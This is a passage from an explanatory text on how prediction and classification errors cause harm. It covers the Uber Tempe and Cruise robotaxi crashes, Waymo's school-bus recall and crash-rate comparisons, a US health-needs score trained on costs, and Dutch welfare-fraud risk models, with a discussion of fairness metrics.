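2. Classification: The software labels the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. Prediction: The software combines the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, with a goal that is typical of its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, gets the goal of continuing along that lane.
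4. Planning: If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the car slows down or steers away.

A driverless car reacts to the path its software predicts for an object, so a wrong category matters mainly because it can make that prediction wrong. If the software misclassifies a cyclist riding along a lane as a vehicle, the predicted path is nearly the same and the car probably behaves well. But if it misclassifies a woman walking across the lane as a vehicle, it predicts that she will travel along the lane, and the car keeps going.

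Uber's software had rules that made such mistakes worse. Whenever it changed an object's category, it stopped using the object's tracking history. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

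### Tempe, March 2018

At about ten at night on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
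| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

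The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as an object that had just appeared and wasn't moving. The only categories that lasted long enough for a new history to build up were "vehicle" and "bicycle", and in those cases the software assumed she would travel along the lane. Until the last moments, neither prediction put her in the car's path.

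A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would still have given the car time to stop. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), it was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It would have travelled about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping.

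By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within those limits. The software then delayed its response for one second while it verified the hazard. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert told her to. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

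Uber accepted more missed emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms, the same trade-off between false negatives and false positives as in the bank example. It relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, but she had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works, and listed Uber's weak oversight of operators as a contributing factor. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

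Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The software misclassified Herzberg when it labelled her a vehicle. It also missed context, because it had stopped using her movement over the previous seconds, which the sensors had recorded. With that history, it could have predicted a path across the road even for an object labelled "other". The NTSB also found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. That is closer to overgeneralisation, because many pedestrians cross at crosswalks but not all do.

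Uber's fixes are consistent with this diagnosis. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

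Cruise's software had to classify the collision before choosing what to do next. Cruise explained in a recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after many side impacts because it clears the road.

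As in Tempe, some of the missing information had been available. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's finding that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car hit her. After the impact, a camera on the taxi's left side still had her feet and lower legs in view. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her. The software also misjudged the taxi's position and didn't register that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

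The car misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was underneath it. A driver who had just seen a woman land in front of the car and felt a bump would probably not have moved the car until they found her. Exponent also concluded that a human would have done better.

Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed their software so that they would stay still in similar cases. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that the state did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after.

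### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm when they stop to let children on or off. In Texas, drivers in both directions must generally stop until the bus has finished. In autumn 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began stopping for school buses and then driving on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to let it through. The error occurred at the prediction step, where the software gave too little weight to context, since a bus with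 its stop arm out isn't waiting for other vehicles to clear the road.

Waymo's filing lists 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, and no collisions, between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Austin's district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

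Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The district reported another violation on 1 December, CBT News notes, and the NTSB is investigating one from 12 January 2026, this time involving a wrong answer from a remote worker. According to the agency's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

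On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. The agency says that most of the school-bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. The agency has not yet found that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

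The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the rate dropped considerably. The January case also suggests that some later incidents had causes the fix wasn't meant to address. NHTSA would need to publish the number of incidents and the miles driven in each period to show whether the rate fell.

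### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do in the same cities. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

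The difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers varied a lot between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a Waymo rate 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, so one crash more or less would have changed the result completely. The study left out motorways.

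The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since extended the method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

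These comparisons are imperfect, and the flaws don't all favour Waymo. About half of human crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But driverless taxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and that this accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often a crash injured somebody. Empty seats don't explain, however, why fewer pedestrians were injured or why airbags went off in 82% fewer crashes. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller, but nobody has the mileage data to measure it.

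These results cover only Waymo. Companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody outside Cruise could calculate its crash rate in the same way.

### Whether a lower average is an answer

If Waymo's figures are roughly right, its cars have spared more than 80 pedestrians an injury crash, which outweighs a few strange failures. People who object to driverless cars often accept that human drivers crash more, but complain that the cars make errors an attentive person wouldn't, such as driving off with someone underneath. But an injury is just as bad when its cause is familiar. Human drivers are also unreliable around school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

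I find this reply persuasive as an argument for letting Waymo's cars on the road, but much weaker as a reason not to worry about a particular error, partly because crash rates don't count every error. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, although safety engineers grade a hazard by the injury it could cause. And the Cruise collision would count as one injury crash even if the car had not dragged the woman afterwards.

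An average crash rate also reflects the software the cars were running at the time. A human driver's bad habit affects one car, but Waymo's August release went out to its whole driverless fleet, and no crash record from before that release could have revealed the problem. Uber's record gave no useful warning either. Of the 37 crashes and incidents its test cars had in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the Uber car. But shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, as Waymo tried to do within two weeks.

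Some people could face a higher risk even if the average risk is lower. The pedestrian figures make this unlikely for pedestrians as a whole, but Waymo doesn't publish a rate for children near schools. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, though one collision isn't enough to tell whether children face a higher risk.

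Waymo issued a recall over the school-bus problem despite the good average safety record it reports. Before deciding, its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes a statement in which Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced the recall and cited twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers.

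## A health-needs score that was trained on costs

An accurate model can still cause harm if what it predicts is a poor proxy for what its users need to know. For example, American hospitals and insurers have used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted medical costs well, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the score made Black patients look healthier than they were.

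### How a hospital used the score

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments with a primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who would benefit most. Because hospitals can't observe that benefit in advance, they assume it would be greatest for the patients with the greatest needs, and use software to predict those needs. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

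Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) worked with a large academic hospital and had access to one score's inputs and outputs, the label it was trained to predict, and the patients' medical records. They used data from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. All had health insurance.

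Each year the software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developer had deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme. For others in the top 45%, it sent the patient's doctor some background information and asked whether the programme would help.

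### Equal scores, unequal illness

The audit compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were in the year the score was meant to predict. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

A count of conditions is an imperfect measure, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. Test results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

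Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how many places Black patients had lost because of this. In a simulation, they replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill. The Black share of the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The gap between these figures measures how far the score was from treating equally ill people equally. No real model could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which a hospital doesn't know when it has to choose.

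### Why an accurate prediction understated need

The developer had trained the model to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a reasonable proxy label for need, because sick people cost more on average and one aim of the programmes is to save money. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize" someone's needs and that the data require no cleaning. The rest of the industry used it too. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

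However, spending also depends on whether a sick person gets treatment. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. The audit couldn't establish why. Insured patients may still lack transport or time off work, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Trust may also matter. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

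An invented example shows how this affects a score. Carol and Denise are both 58, and both have diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease. Carol has a salaried job and lives near a clinic, and her care cost $14,000 last year. Denise works hourly shifts, lives two bus rides from the clinic and put off seeing a specialist, so hers cost $8,000. Suppose a model has learned this rule:

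predicted cost = $1,000 + 0.6 × last year's cost + $1,000 × number of chronic conditions

Carol's predicted cost is $13,400 and Denise's is $9,800. If the hospital offers places to everyone above $12,000, Carol gets a nurse and Denise doesn't. With the same past spending, Denise would need three more chronic conditions to qualify.

The following year, Carol's care costs $13,000 and Denise's costs $10,000. Both predictions were within 5% of these amounts, so an engineer who checks the model against spending will count them as successes.

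The same thing happens with whole groups. If a score predicts cost accurately, then roughly

number of conditions at a given score = score ÷ spending per condition

Suppose the health system spends $2,000 per condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. Among patients with a predicted cost of $8,000, White patients will have four conditions on average and Black patients five. Predicting cost more accurately doesn't close this gap, because it comes from unequal spending.

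The real score passed the test the engineer would have run. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is called calibrated when its predictions match the outcomes on average. This one was about equally well calibrated for both groups, so the problem could be found only by comparing the score with something other than cost.

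Leaving race out of the inputs didn't help either. The model could produce this disparity without inferring race from other inputs, such as a postcode. The invented rule would treat a White woman with Denise's job and bus ride exactly as it treats Denise. Black patients lose more places because more of them face such obstacles. The model also harms White patients who face them, but an audit by race won't count that harm.

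This is what *Bias does not equal bias* calls socio-technical bias, so better data could in principle repair it.

### Changing the label

To test this repair, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. None used race. Each model then ranked patients who were not in the training data, and the table describes the 3% it ranked highest.

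| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients. But avoidable cost is the more relevant financial measure, because the programmes don't reduce spending overall and mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital. On that measure, the chronic-conditions model did almost as well as the total-cost model. The avoidable-cost model did better than both, so even a hospital that cared only about money had a reason to change the label. That model also selected many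 more Black patients than the total-cost model.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could have been due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Practical matters such as which clinic a patient attended also affected enrolment, so the doctors weren't solely responsible for who joined.

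The developer, which the study didn't name, repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a combined total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The developer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the audit appeared, the new label was still experimental, and the researchers hoped to build it into a future version. Scientific American asked eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment.

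After the audit, predicting future medical expenses remained a common way to choose patients for these programmes, according to Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. They agree that the label was the problem and that developers can fix it.

Recorded diagnoses are a better label, but they also depend on access to doctors, though probably less than spending does. Coots and colleagues reduced this problem for diabetes by using a label that combined a blood test given to everyone in a national survey with people's answers about whether a doctor had diagnosed them. The answers alone would have missed people who had diabetes but hadn't seen a doctor. Even a perfect measure of illness would not show who benefits most from a nurse's help, which is what the hospital wants to know.

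### Race as an input, and equal rates

Some researchers would rather give a model the patient's race, so that it can correct its predictions for each group. This would probably have done little for the cost score, because patients with the same score already had similar costs whatever their race. The model would have become slightly better at predicting costs, but the score was meant to measure health needs.

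With a sound label, race can make predictions more accurate, but the benefit may be small. Coots and colleagues built two simple models of diabetes risk from survey data on about 18,000 people. The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Adding race largely corrected these errors, but 94% of people got the same screening advice from both models. Those whose advice changed were mostly close to the threshold, where screening does little good or harm. The researchers estimate that using race increased the total benefit of screening by 0.2%. A doctor might reasonably give up that benefit to avoid suggesting that race is a biological cause of disease.

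Sometimes a better measurement removes the need to choose. Older equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test results, and critics said this made them look too healthy to need a transplant. Many hospitals dropped the adjustment, but the estimates for Black patients then tended to be too low. A newer equation uses a blood protein called cystatin C instead of race and is roughly accurate for both groups.

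Another proposal is to require equal selection rates or equal error rates across groups. Coots and colleagues argue that this can harm the people it is meant to protect, because it ignores differences in need. Their main example is lung cancer screening, where a scan is worthwhile for someone whose risk is above about 2%. In the data they used, 74% of Black people were above that level, compared with 62% of White people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people. To screen 62% of every group, doctors would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with risks as low as 1.2%, and turn away Black people with risks between 2% and about 2.6%.

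Equalising the error rates has a similar effect. With a 2% threshold for everyone, screening would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer but 10% of Black people with it. Missing about 15% in every group would require lowering the threshold to 1.1% for Hispanic people and raising it to 2.3% for Black people.

The argument is strong when the risk estimates are accurate for each group and the threshold is set where benefits equal costs. The cost score doesn't meet the first condition because it was inaccurate about need, so the argument doesn't justify the score. The audit's results do support Coots and colleagues in a way their paper doesn't mention. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the top group. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients, and equalising the rates would have removed about a third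 of the Black patients from the top group.

Error rates would have misled the auditor if they were calculated from the same label, cost. By that label, Denise is a true negative, because the model predicted that her care would cost little and it did. An auditor has to decide what counts as need before comparing errors between groups can be informative. Even then, error rates can conflict with other measures of fairness.

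Coots and colleagues accept that when something is scarce, as donor kidneys are, policymakers may prefer some parity between groups, even if a healthier patient sometimes goes first. They want policymakers to make that choice openly instead of building it into a distorted estimate of someone's health.

### American rules in 2026

The cost score is a clear case of what American lawyers call disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages one group without anyone intending it. In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped treating disparate impact as a violation of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department had made the same change to its own rules in December 2025. HHS argues that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination, and that the old rules encouraged hospitals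 to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, but such evidence would be little use against a developer that had deliberately left race out.

The change affects government enforcement more than private lawsuits. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains.

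A more specific rule is still in force. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and in 2024 HHS extended its regulations to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, hospitals, doctors and insurers must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. A federal court later struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among those struck down, and it confirms that the rest remain in force.

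Hospitals following this rule might still have missed the bias in the cost score. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that organisations must make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The cost score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. But a hospital that chose its checks based on those inputs would have looked for bias against women or older people, and might never have compared Black and White patients.

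Enforcement is also uncertain. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology noted in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and was reorganising, which left its intentions unclear. The courts also haven't settled whether Section 1557 covers disparate impact. A case that could have answered the question reached the Supreme Court but was dismissed. In that case, people with HIV objected to an insurance plan that made them use mail-order pharmacies (CHLPI, 2025).

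Disclosure could help hospitals notice when a score was trained on the wrong measure. A 2023 federal rule requires companies that sell certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how they built and tested it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). In December 2025 the HHS office responsible for health technology proposed to abolish these "model cards". Its final rule, issued in October 2026, kept most of the proposal's core objectives but was much less sweeping, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026). If the final rule abolished the model cards, a hospital will have to ask the vendor whether a "health-needs" score really predicts cost. Patients are even less likely to find out, since someone in Denise's position may never learn that the programme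 exists.

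## Welfare-fraud scores in the Netherlands

Welfare-fraud scores help officials decide whom to investigate. The Dutch tax authority's risk model used nationality as an input and became part of a scandal that led the government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam later built a model meant to avoid such mistakes, tested it for bias several times, and abandoned it after a short trial.

### What the tax authority's model scored

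The Netherlands helps parents pay for childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated how officials used applicants' nationality. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran a risk model every month before it paid out childcare and housing benefits. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones. Officials checked those with the highest scores by hand, and new applicants got no money until the check was over.

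The state secretary for finance described the model in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2022). A high score was supposed to indicate a high risk of errors in the application. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the authority had confused errors with fraud.

The model used two inputs related to nationality. One recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The other was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the authority used to work out how long the applicant had been in the country, and which could also single out immigrants who had become Dutch. Foreign nationality could never put an application in the top group by itself, but it made that outcome more likely. The people the model selected were disproportionately single, poor and without Dutch nationality.

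In July 2020 the data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority also found this use unnecessary because less intrusive methods were available, according to a 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The tax authority permanently shut down the model the same month, July 2020, and was fined in December 2021.

### What the law and the officials added

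The model selected applications, but officials decided what happened to them. According to the government's written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the officials received only a citizen service number for each case, and nobody told them why the model had selected it. They therefore could not judge whether the reason was good.

Until the end of 2019, officials applied the law so strictly that they could stop a parent's childcare benefit and reclaim it because a document was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in benefit and owed the nursery another €1,500, of which she paid €1,300. An official could demand the whole €10,000 back because she had paid €200 too little.

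In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits agency that used to be part of the tax authority, tried to separate the model's effects from those of the officials. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of which were for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases, and reclaimed an average of 45% of the childcare benefit.

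Many of these parents may have been entitled to the money but failed to prove it in time, so the 60% to 70% is not a reliable measure of the model's precision. In a sample of 600 childcare cases that the model had selected, officials wrote to 448 parents for more information, and 221 sent no reply or an incomplete one. The law required a reminder before officials stopped a benefit, but only 71 of the 221 got one. In some procedures, officials sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time.

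Officials also marked 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 childcare applications as involving "intent or gross negligence". They could then refuse the parent a personal repayment plan. In some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for officials to apply this label, even if nobody had examined the parent's intent.

The agency compared the 600 childcare cases with 600 that officials had selected by a simpler rule, which targeted large benefits. It found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. In each group, the agency had chosen 100 cases because the parents were already recognised as victims. Among the remaining 500 in each group, parents were later recognised as victims in 146 of the model's cases and 145 of the others. The agency was investigating itself, but two outside professors checked the design and results.

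This is good evidence that the harsh treatment didn't depend on the model. But it doesn't clear the model, because the comparison was with other people under investigation. The sample also contained equal numbers of cases with each outcome, such as a stopped or an increased benefit, so it couldn't show which method led to cuts more often. For any applicant,

chance of harm = chance of selection × chance of harm once selected

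The model raised the chance of selection for people without Dutch nationality, and selection was dangerous because of the strict law and how it was enforced. The same discrimination would have done much less damage if a high score had led only to a helpful phone call.

Officials also used the model's scores beyond their original purpose. They added the scores to fraud investigations, chose addresses for joint inspections with them, and used them in a project on terrorist financing. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing the scores in joint projects had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

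### The victims and their compensation

Nobody knows exactly how many families the scandal harmed. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen september-december 2025* (2026).

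Only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected had been recognised as victims by January 2024. Even if that number has grown, other checks must have selected most of the victims.

The official count may be much too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources close to the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry didn't explicitly deny this, but said it couldn't draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were real victims. The count also leaves out any victims who never applied.

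Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000. About 60% received that minimum, and the average was about €40,400. By the end of 2025 the government had paid out more than €1.7 billion, according to its answers to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The government doesn't plan to reclaim money from parents it recognised by mistake.

Parents whose losses were greater can ask for more, but the handling of these claims is behind schedule. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of them completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. The state may also owe money to the victims' children. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) drew attention to a judgment, published on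 25 November 2026, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker normally looked for irregularities and sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial screening so that investigators could examine fewer people and find more errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

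The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it relatively easy to see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

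Rotterdam used a model that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city admitted that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists tested it, found bias against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, and published their results in 2023. Rotterdam eventually suspended the model.

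Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, objected. It persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

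### Measuring fairness between groups

Amsterdam first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this original model. In these figures, an application is "sound" if investigators saw no reason to investigate it.

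| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged applications, as a share of all applications | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | Flagged sound applications, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | Correct flags, as a share of all flags | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of all applications | 13.7% | 17.7% |

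Each row can serve as a definition of fairness if the two groups must have the same figure. Equal selection rates mean that officials investigate the same share of each group. Equal false positive rates mean that people with sound applications face the same risk of a needless investigation in both groups. Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be right for both groups.

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but on precision it was biased against Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

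The same disagreement arose in the United States over COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than White defendants to have a high score. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-scoring defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both statements could be true. When groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally precise for both usually can't also give non-reoffenders in each group the same chance of a high score.

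She uses only the definitions in her argument. For a group of N applicants, p is the base rate of errors, FNR is the model's false negative rate (the share of errors it misses), PPV is its precision and FPR is its false positive rate.

1. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N applications.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so it wrongly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV applications.
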